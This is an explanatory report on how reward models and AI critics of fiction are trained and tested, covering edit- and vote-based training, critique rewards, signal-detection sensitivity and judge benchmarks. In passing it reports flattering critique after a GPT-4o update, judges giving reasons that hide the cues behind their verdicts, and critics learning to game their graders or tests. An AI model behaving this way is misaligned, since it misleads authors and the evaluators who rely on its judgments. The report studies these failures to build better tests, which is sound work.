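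When the models did suggest changes, they often missed the planted flaw. Readers scored each piece of feedback from 0 to 1 for whether it addressed the flaw, with half marks for a partial match. The average was 0.58 for stories translated back and forth, 0.37 for deletions and 0.38 for swaps. A reader can notice odd phrasing in a single sentence but has to see how the other sentences fit together to notice a missing event. People's feedback on the stories more often concerned coherence, spelling and grammar, while the models commented more on style and on material to add or remove.

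Telling a model that the story contained one problem and asking it to find that problem did not help. Feedback from this prompt scored 0.44 for addressing what readers considered the biggest problem, compared with 0.72 for a bulleted list covering several kinds of flaw. A list is more likely to include the right point, but the author then has to find it. PaperCritic's improvement on planted problems in stories suggests that training may help more than prompting.

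### Training on professional edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained their reward model on LAMP, a collection of 1,282 model-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. The writers made about eight changes to each paragraph and scored it from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers trained on 1,000 of these examples, treating the edited version as better.

Here is how a single edit can train a reward model. Suppose a model wrote "Her heart was a shattered mirror of a thousand goodbyes" and an editor changed it to "She washed his mug and hung it back on its hook." The reward model scores the draft r₁ and the edited sentence r₂. The pairwise loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the editor's choice:

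loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(r₁ − r₂)))

| | Draft, r₁ | Edited sentence, r₂ | Probability that the edit is better | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2 | 0.7 | 38% | 0.97 |
| After training | 0.4 | 1.9 | 82% | 0.20 |

Training lowers the loss by raising the edited sentence's score relative to the draft's. A pair that the model already orders correctly has a small loss and changes the model's weights less. The most accurate model in the study used a close variant of this loss. It compared the two paragraphs to predict which one was edited, and also learned to predict the writers' scores.

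A reward model learns more precisely from a story paired with its edited version than from two unrelated stories. The two versions share characters, events and most of their wording, so the model can lower its loss only by responding to what the editor changed. A preference between unrelated stories could be due to plot, style, subject or length.

The weakness is that the worse text is always written by a model. A reward model can therefore score well by learning to recognize machine prose, and the benchmark results suggest that much of the improvement came from this. The edit-trained model beat o3 by 10 points overall, but by only 4.4 points when Synthetic Mirror, where detecting machine text is enough to choose correctly, was excluded. It scored 67.3% on the human-only pairs, slightly below o1, and 51% on the pairs that crowd-workers had judged.

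Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way has not fully learned to reward better human writing. For a later analysis, they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each automatically scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, each scored 7.5. These scores reflect the writers' standing, since nobody had rated the paragraphs individually.

The edit-trained reward model was still useful for improving machine prose. The researchers generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts and used the model to pick one version per draft. Nine professional writers then ranked that version against the original draft and a randomly chosen edit. The average ranks were 1.58 for the model's choice, 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point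 or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

### Training on readers' votes

Votes are far more plentiful than edits, and LitBench supplies 43,827 training pairs from Reddit. Fein and colleagues used them to train two kinds of reward model, one that returns only a score and one that writes out its judgment. Both matched readers' preferences on 78% of the test pairs, 5 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In an online study, the reward models' rankings of newly generated stories also came closer to people's preferences.

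Ying and colleagues object that Reddit votes mix preference with popularity and timing. A story posted early in the day may collect more votes than a better one posted at night. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimate how much such cues matter. They trained a model to predict which stories on the Reddit forum WritingPrompts would get many votes, and it reached an AUROC of 0.79. They estimate that adjusting for cues unrelated to quality would lower this to about 0.73, which would mean that about a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing came from those cues. The rest of the advantage may still reflect lay taste, including the preference for easy reading that Chakrabarty and Dhillon found.

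Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, collected about 100,000 pairs, only some of which depend on readers' behaviour:

| Basis for preferring one story | Pairs |
|---|---|
| It had more readers than a similar human story | about 6,000 |
| A person wrote it, and a model rewrote it for the worse | about 30,000 |
| The model that continued it had seen the human author's continuation | about 10,000 |
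| Another model preferred it | the remaining 54,000 or so |

A large readership means that many people opened a story, but they may not have liked it. The next two rows depend on assumptions that the researchers checked on only 20 examples each. More than half of the pairs train the new model to copy another model's preferences.

The resulting reward model, based on Qwen3 8B, chose the best of four stories 75.0% of the time on a benchmark of 1,133 cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The base model scored 53.5%, and GPT-4o, the best of the existing judges, scored 66.3%. The same training raised a Llama model only to 61.4%.

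Models also strongly influenced the benchmark's answers. Four models ranked the stories, and if they broadly agreed, their majority verdict became the answer after a human check. People ranked the stories only when the models strongly disagreed. A person checking a plausible verdict may tend to accept it, so a high score on this benchmark partly reflects agreement with other models.

The reward model trained on professional edits scored 24.0% on the same benchmark, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o was the best existing judge on this benchmark but did worse than guessing on the Writing Quality Benchmark. The edit-trained model had learned from paragraphs rather than whole stories, which may explain part of its failure. But professional writers supplied most of the answers in one benchmark and models supplied most in the other, so a judge that shares the first group's taste may score poorly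 by the second group's standards. A developer has to decide whose taste a critic should learn before deciding which reward model is best.

### Training on critiques and reasons

A generative reward model writes an analysis before it gives a verdict. On WritingPreferenceBench, four conventional reward models averaged 52.7%, which Ying and colleagues contrast with 81.8% for generative ones. But 81.8% is the English score of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6% across the two languages. All three averaged 64.6% over both languages.

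The 52.7% average may also contain an error. Two of the conventional models, built by different developers and of very different sizes, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres. Leaving out both models raises the average only to 54.7%, so the conclusion about conventional models would probably still hold. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in their training data. Prompted judges gained nothing from reasoning, and LitBench's two kinds of trained model scored the same. Reasoning therefore seems to help only some models, possibly when training has taught them which reasons matter.

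Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, tried to teach such reasons from expert verdicts. Professional screenwriters chose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs but did not explain their choices. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote an analysis of each pair with the stories in one order and then in the other. The researchers kept an analysis only if Gemini agreed with the screenwriters both times, which left about 1,400 examples. Gemini therefore passed this test on only about a third of the pairs. A judge that ignored quality but made the same choice in either order would have passed on about half.

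The researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on these 1,400 analyses, then used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on other pairs where several models agreed. A correct verdict received a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. They gave more weight to confident mistakes and less to correct answers the model already gave confidently. The final model agreed with screenwriters on 68% of the 500 test pairs, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

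Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model that writes a worthless analysis will still choose the right one about half the time. This reward will then reinforce the analysis along with the verdict. A critic trained this way would give authors reasons that have little to do with the quality of their stories.

EnGRICH, the system from Li, Wang and colleagues, uses human critiques to reduce this problem. It has 12,000 preference pairs with written critiques and 48,000 without. A second model learns from the critiques to list the key points that a good analysis of a given pair should cover. It then marks each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong. If m points are covered, u are missing and e are wrong, the analysis scores

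2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the list has four points, and the analysis covers two, misses one and gets one wrong. The score is 4/(4 + 1 + 2) = 0.57. A wrong verdict earns 0 however good the analysis is. A correct verdict earns 1 plus a multiple of this score, so a lucky guess with poor reasons earns less than a correct verdict with good ones.

Rewarding the model for covering the key points improved its critiques. For the version based on Google's Gemma 3, 17.1% of correct verdicts had unreliable critiques, compared with 25.8% without this reward. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones. The test and most of the training data used general chatbot answers. The human critiques came from HelpSteer3, a general collection of feedback on such answers, so the experiment doesn't show what critiques by novelists or editors would teach.

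For stories, the gains in accuracy were small. On LitBench, the Gemma version reached 69.6%, against 69.3% for the best rival training method. A smaller Qwen version beat its best rival by 1.4 points. Both remain well below Fein and colleagues' specialised models, which reached 78%. EnGRICH beat the best rivals by 3 to 4 points on another test. Judging by its name and published scores, this test is the set of 1,959 crowd-judged pairs from the Writing Quality Benchmark.

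### Can taste be put into words?

These training methods reflect different views of what taste is. If readers judge stories by criteria they can state, a developer can write the criteria down, or extract them from critiques as Li and colleagues do, and train a model to apply them. But a model can learn readers' taste only from examples if they recognize good writing without being able to say why it is good.

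Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's preferences can be put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including fiction, humour and mathematics, with records of the votes, acceptances or awards the texts had received. For each task they compared two predictors. One used only the scores that programs or a language model gave each text on stated criteria. The other also learned directly from the text and the outcomes. The difference between their AUROCs is the articulability gap.

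The researchers used several algorithms to search the data for criteria that predicted the outcome. For stories on WritingPrompts, the best included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, a rhythm that holds up when read aloud, and small tensions that keep people reading. The AUROC for predicting votes was 0.607 with 8 criteria and 0.665 with 144, and the researchers estimate that finding more would raise it no higher than 0.668. The model that learned from the text reached 0.79. Since guessing gives 0.5, the 144 criteria achieved 0.165 of that model's 0.29 gain over guessing, or 57%.

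Spangher and colleagues conclude that better judges would not close this gap. They estimate that an ideal judge would improve the criteria-based predictor by at most 0.031 on any task, and they tried more flexible ways of combining the criteria without success. But part of the gap comes from the popularity cues that inflate the 0.79. Against the adjusted figure of 0.73, the gap would be about half as large, or somewhat more than half if the same adjustment also lowers the criteria-based score.

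The gap may also reflect models' difficulty in applying criteria that people can state. Two people who compared texts with large gaps to texts with small ones noticed clear writing, surprising endings and novelty. They could name these qualities but found it hard to describe them precisely enough for a model to detect. A human editor told that a story should surprise the reader already knows what counts as a surprise from reading many other stories. Spangher and colleagues accept that what can be articulated depends on the judge, and they do not claim to have shown that the gap consists of tacit knowledge.

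In fiction, stated criteria predicted the selections on expert best-of lists as well as learning from the text did. Across all fields, expert selections were the most articulable and community votes the least. This fits the finding that trained writers often cite the same passages to justify their choices, while lay readers agree much less and give vaguer reasons. However, expert selections are generally harder to predict, so both methods may have missed the same subtler qualities.

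Spangher and colleagues compared the two predictors on groups of stories in which readers had chosen one winner. When the predictors favoured different stories and one was right, the model trained on the text was correct about three times in five. They also found that giving more weight to stated criteria made a model lose some of the unstated preferences it had learned.

A model trained on examples is therefore better at predicting which story a large online audience will like. It has no demonstrated advantage in predicting the taste of literary experts, and stated criteria also give the author reasons for the judgment. EnGRICH's small gains on LitBench are only weak evidence against criteria, because LitBench uses community votes, the kind of preference that criteria capture least well.

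## Testing whether a critic separates strong work from weak

After a developer decides whose taste a critic should learn, someone has to check whether the critic has learned it. A critic can give scores close to human averages, satisfy its users or find many faults without being able to tell strong work from weak, but these results are the usual evidence.

A judge that gives every work the same middling score can agree closely with human averages. A rank correlation exposes that judge, but not a judge that has learned which surface features go with high marks. If the longer essays in a test set are usually better, a judge that only counts words will rank them fairly well. Human preferences can also be the wrong standard. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges chose the objectively correct answer, and GPT-4o did barely better than chance.

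Users may be satisfied with a critique because they enjoyed the praise, as happened with the GPT-4o update, or because they read too quickly. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, says that people who vote on public leaderboards often compare two responses for only a few seconds, which favours confident, polished prose. It has seen stories with continuity errors, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. Each author also sees only their own critique, so nobody notices if the critic tells every author the same thing.

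A critic can find more faults by listing more of them, and the AAAI-26 benchmark of planted flaws would not penalise it for doing so. A critic that listed the same twenty common faults for every manuscript would often be right.

### Building a better test

A better test uses matched versions of the same work. Testers take a sound story or paper and make a copy with one serious flaw, such as a missing event or a conclusion that the data contradict. Like Dycke and Gurevych, they also make a copy with harmless changes, to catch critics that react to any edit. The critic reads each version in a separate conversation.

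People then need to check that the damaged work is actually worse. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a Gemini model damage chatbot answers, for instance by deleting a crucial detail or swapping cause and effect. In a manual check, 92% of 64 damaged answers to difficult technical and reasoning questions were wrong, but only 59% of 32 damaged pieces of creative writing were. Swapping cause and effect ruins an explanation of inflation but may not harm a story.

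The flaws should also vary in difficulty. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash try to repair the damaged technical answers, then judge pairs of repairs by a smaller model, where only one repair in each pair had fixed the flaw. Gemini chose the right repair 88% of the time for answers it could fix unaided, but 72% of the time for those it had fixed only with a hint. A test made up of flaws that models easily notice will therefore overstate a model critic's ability. Including flaws that editors found in real drafts would make the test more realistic.

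The test also needs works of known rank, because planted flaws can't show whether a critic recognises a story that is intact but dull. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Eleven professional evaluators scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance after practising with a rubric for eight hours. The texts in each pair have similar lengths, so a critic can't pick the better one by counting words. The benchmark leaves out ties, but a tester could keep some to see whether the critic invents differences between equally good works.

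A few very easy pairs are also useful, such as a good story and a copy with its paragraphs shuffled. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared models before and after the later stages of training. When asked which story was more creative, every judge that had gone through those stages failed a basic competence check that both base models passed. Testers should therefore try several wordings of the question before they conclude that a model cannot tell strong work from weak.

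Next, the testers submit the same works under different claimed authors, such as a student, a famous novelist and the user. Each work should appear under every name, so that differences in quality cancel out and any remaining difference in scores comes from the name. Gemini 3, which marked the blogger's novel down sharply after one added sentence, would probably have failed this check.

The testers should run every version several times to separate random variation from the critic's stable judgments, and in both orders if the critic compares texts. They should repeat the whole test after each model update, because an update can change both how severe the critic is and how closely it agrees with people.

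Finally, experts read the critic's comments on the strong works and count the false complaints, including trivial points presented as serious ones. They can't assume every complaint about an intact work is false, since published stories and accepted papers have real faults too.

### Separating sensitivity from severity

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint sounds and lights, separates the ability to detect something from the willingness to report it. Let H be the share of damaged works that a critic flags as seriously flawed, and F the share of intact works that it flags. The critic's sensitivity is

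d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z is the inverse of Φ, so z(p) is the point on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the curve below it. Here are a harsh critic and a selective one:

| Critic | Damaged works flagged (H) | Intact works flagged (F) | z(H) | z(F) | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 95% | 90% | 1.645 | 1.282 | 0.36 |
| Selective | 70% | 20% | 0.524 | −0.842 | 1.37 |

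The harsh critic would beat the selective one by 95% to 70% on a test that measured only recall, the share of damaged works flagged. A critic that flagged every work without reading it would score 100%. But if half the works are damaged, a flag from the harsh critic raises the probability that a work is damaged only from 50% to 51%, while a flag from the selective critic raises it to 78%.

The formula assumes that the critic's impressions of damaged and intact works are normally distributed with the same spread. Sensitivity is the difference between the two groups' means divided by that spread, the same ratio as in the comparison of GPT-5 with human reviewers. The harsh critic's sensitivity corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60, and the selective critic's to 0.83. If the selective critic lowered its threshold until it also flagged 90% of intact works, it would flag 99.6% of the damaged ones.

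An editor may still want a low threshold when missing a flaw is serious, but the harsh critic is a poor choice even then. Suppose the pile contains equal numbers of damaged and intact works. The selective critic is better than the harsh one unless a missed flaw is more than 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm. But once a missed flaw is more than twice as bad, flagging everything is better than using the harsh critic.

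Recall alone would also overstate the performance of the models in *Help Me Write a Story*, because they suggested changes to intact stories almost as often as to stories with a missing sentence. Their sensitivity was about 0.07.

A good critic can score poorly if the test works are damaged carelessly. Suppose 41% of the supposedly damaged works are actually fine, as human checkers found for the creative writing in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study. The selective critic, which flags 70% of damaged works and 20% of sound ones, would flag 0.59 × 70% + 0.41 × 20%, or about 50%, of these works. Its measured sensitivity would fall from 1.37 to about 0.83.

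### A datasheet for model judges

Dark current is the small current a light sensor produces even in complete darkness. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) look for the equivalent in model judges by giving them pairs of empty, blank or identical answers. The correct verdict is a tie, so any preference is false. They also propose a datasheet for each judge, like those that come with measuring instruments.

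Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of empty or blank answers, but in none of the 40 comparisons of identical real answers. The 80 comparisons repeated the same few prompts, so they show a fault with unusual inputs more than a general tendency to pick a winner when the answers don't differ. The fault could still affect a system that sometimes sends the model an empty file.

The datasheet also reports how small a difference the judge can detect. Each of ten tasks has a checklist of five required elements. For each task, the researchers built a series of answers of similar length, each containing everything in the previous answer plus one more element, so the order of the answers is known without a vote. The judge compares answers that differ by one to five elements, and the datasheet records the smallest difference at which it chooses the fuller answer at least 75% of the time.

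Other pairs contain the same elements in different words, and the judge sees each pair in both orders. If it prefers the same text both times, it is responding to the wording. If it prefers whichever text comes first, it is responding to the position. A single count of false preferences would combine these two effects.

Qwen2.5 32B, used as a judge, declared a winner in 26% of the comparisons between equally complete answers. Stricter instructions on when to declare a winner reduced this to zero, but the judge's detection rate for a one-element difference also fell, from 94% to 50%. It could still detect a difference of five elements. The instructions raised the judge's threshold for declaring a winner without making it better at detecting small differences.

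The researchers also tried strict instructions on 102 pairs of chatbot answers from a public benchmark, each in both orders:

| Judge | Instructions | Correct | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |

Strict instructions led Qwen2.5 to declare more ties, which halved its mistakes but also reduced its correct verdicts by 48. Qwen3.6 also declared more ties but made more mistakes, so telling a judge to be strict can make it both less decisive and less accurate.

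Some judges pass this kind of test easily. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 small programs, each with a harmlessly rewritten copy and a faulty one, and checked how all three behaved on every permitted input. Qwen3.8, gpt-oss and Nemotron 3 rated every harmless rewrite as tied with the original. Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss also chose the working program over the faulty one at least 95% of the time.

Stories are harder to grade this way, because adding a required element doesn't necessarily make a story better. The checklist measures whether a judge notices completeness, and Usami and colleagues don't present it as a general measure of quality. A judge of fiction should pass the tests with empty and identical inputs, but passing them is little evidence that it has good taste.

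Averages can also hide a serious weakness. On 485 further pairs, a Qwen3.5 judge with strict instructions matched the benchmark's labels in 80% of comparisons overall, but in only 38% of those that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions. Testers should therefore report results separately for each genre and type of flaw.

### Judgemark

EQ-Bench's *Judgemark* tests how well a judge of creative writing separates texts by different models. In the original version, the judge reads 19 pieces by each of 19 models, 361 in all, and scores each piece on 36 narrow criteria. The judge's final mark is the average of four measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

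- the average Pearson (ordinary) correlation between its scores for the 19 models and their positions on two other leaderboards;
- the average Kendall correlation with the same leaderboards;
- an F-statistic, which compares how much scores vary between models with how much they vary among pieces by the same model;
- the standard deviation of the models' scores.

A judge scores well on the correlations if it ranks the writers in the same order as the leaderboards, but those leaderboards measure general ability and popularity more than literary merit. A judge can inflate the standard deviation just by stretching its scores. Stretching doesn't change the F-statistic, because it affects variation between writers and variation within each writer's work equally. EQ-Bench warns that 19 pieces per writer leave wide margins of error.

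By June 2026, Judgemark had reached a fourth version. The developer selfhypnosis-ai adapted its method to test a small judge of its own that compares texts in pairs, as described in selfhypnosis-ai's *Model Card* (2026). The judge compared texts by 101 models on 32 prompts, and the results gave each model an Elo rating for each prompt. The formula for separability is

100 × (0.5ω² + 0.5δ) / 0.75

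Here ω² is the share of the variation in ratings that depends on which model wrote the text. To calculate δ, every rating of one model's texts is compared with every rating of another's. The value for that pair of models is the absolute difference between the share of comparisons in which the first model's rating is higher and the share in which the second's is higher, and δ is the average over all pairs. The judge had an ω² of 0.681 and a δ of 0.638, for a separability of 87.9.

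Neither part of the formula depends on whether the judge prefers the better writers. If the judge had ranked all 101 models in exactly the reverse order, its separability would still have been 87.9. A judge that consistently favoured one company's style would also score well. The wide range of models also raised the score, since it is easy to tell a Llama model with 1 billion parameters from Claude Opus 4.7.

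The same judge did much worse on close cases. On 500 pairs of similar length and quality, it chose the better text in both presentation orders 59.8% of the time. A judge that picked a text at random but kept its choice when the order changed would have scored 50%. Claude models decided which text was better, so the 59.8% measures agreement with Claude. A high separability score is therefore worth little without evidence that experts would rank the texts the same way.

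The formula's results also depend on its inputs. When selfhypnosis-ai used it to measure how stable the overall ranking was across different selections of prompts, the judge scored 114.7, above the nominal maximum of 100.

### Checking the critique against the score

To check whether a critic's critiques support its scores, testers can remove the scores, show readers the critiques of two works and ask which work the critic rated higher. If readers can't tell, the critiques don't support the scores. For many reviews, it might take less work to replace the readers with a program like Filippas and colleagues', which predicts stars from employers' comments.

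Matched versions of a work, one intact and one with a planted flaw, allow a closer check of whether the critic's score falls when it notices the flaw. Suppose the critic scores the damaged version lower for 60 works out of 100 and names the flaw in 40. If the two were unrelated, both would happen in about 24 works. If both happen in 38, the score usually falls when the critic notices the flaw. If both happen in 25, something else is probably lowering the score.

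Testers can also fix only the weakness the critic rated most serious and resubmit the work as new. The score should rise more than it does after an unrelated edit. If it doesn't, and the critic reports another equally serious weakness after each fix, the critic's complaints probably have little to do with the work.

A critic may give a convincing reason that isn't the real reason for its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025), a study of "unacknowledged shortcut bias", attached cues to 100 pairs of stories from LitBench and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose one story from each pair and give a short reason. If a verdict changes with the cue while the reason mentions only plot and style, the reason doesn't explain the verdict. Testers can apply the same check when they change a work's claimed author.

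A critic's scores can be consistent with its critiques even if it doesn't separate strong work from weak. For example, a critic that gives every story a 7 and the same lukewarm paragraph is perfectly consistent.

### When a critic has learned the test

A test becomes less informative once developers use it to choose between versions of a critic or to reward one. Heilig suspected that OpenAI had adapted a model to recognise his published nonsense phrases. The best protection is to keep some of the works private and build a fresh set by the same method for each round of testing. If a critic's scores rise on the old works but not on the fresh ones, it has probably learned the test.

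Testers can then change the genre or the kind of damage. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned judges generally do worse on questions they haven't seen in training, so a lower score on unfamiliar material doesn't prove that anyone trained on the test. A fairer comparison is with a critic that never had access to the test. If both critics' scores fall by the same amount, the new material is probably just harder.

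Another warning sign is a new habit that happens to score well with the grader, such as PaperCritic's tendency to ask questions. A critic may also learn to recognise the style of the model that planted the flaws. This can be tested by having the same model make harmless edits to copies of the work, since a critic that had learned the style would start flagging those copies too.

### How many works a test needs

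Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends checking a judge against 30 to 50 examples that people have rated. That is enough to catch a judge that fails badly. But if a critic puts 75% of 50 pairs in the right order, the 95% margin of error is 12 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish it from a critic of similar accuracy.

Suppose one critic orders 75% of pairs correctly and another orders 70%, and both judge the same pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

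n = 7.85 × (D − g²) / g²

pairs, where g is the difference in accuracy (here 0.05) and D is the share of pairs that only one of the critics gets right.

| Difference in accuracy (g) | Pairs only one critic gets right (D) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 40% | about 1,250 |
| 5 points | 20% | about 620 |
| 10 points | 20% | about 150 |

If the two critics make their mistakes independently, D is 40%. Critics built on similar models often make the same mistakes, which lowers both D and the number of pairs needed. With 263 pairs and a D of 20%, a test could reliably detect a difference of about 8 points. The harsh and selective critics differ so much that about 100 damaged and 100 intact works would be enough to tell them apart.

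Running a critic repeatedly on the same works can't replace testing it on more works. Running it 20 times on each of 50 stories produces 1,000 verdicts, but the result still depends on which 50 stories the testers chose. Several damaged copies of one story also provide less evidence than the same number of different stories.

Detecting rare errors also takes a large sample. In Usami and colleagues' tests, a judge that showed no false preference in 102 comparisons of identical answers could have a true error rate of up to 2.9%, at 95% confidence. A judge with two false preferences in 102 could have a true rate of up to 6%, so it did not meet the researchers' 5% limit even though its observed rate was only 2%. By the same calculation, a critic that makes no false complaints about 20 strong works could still make them about up to 14% of strong works.
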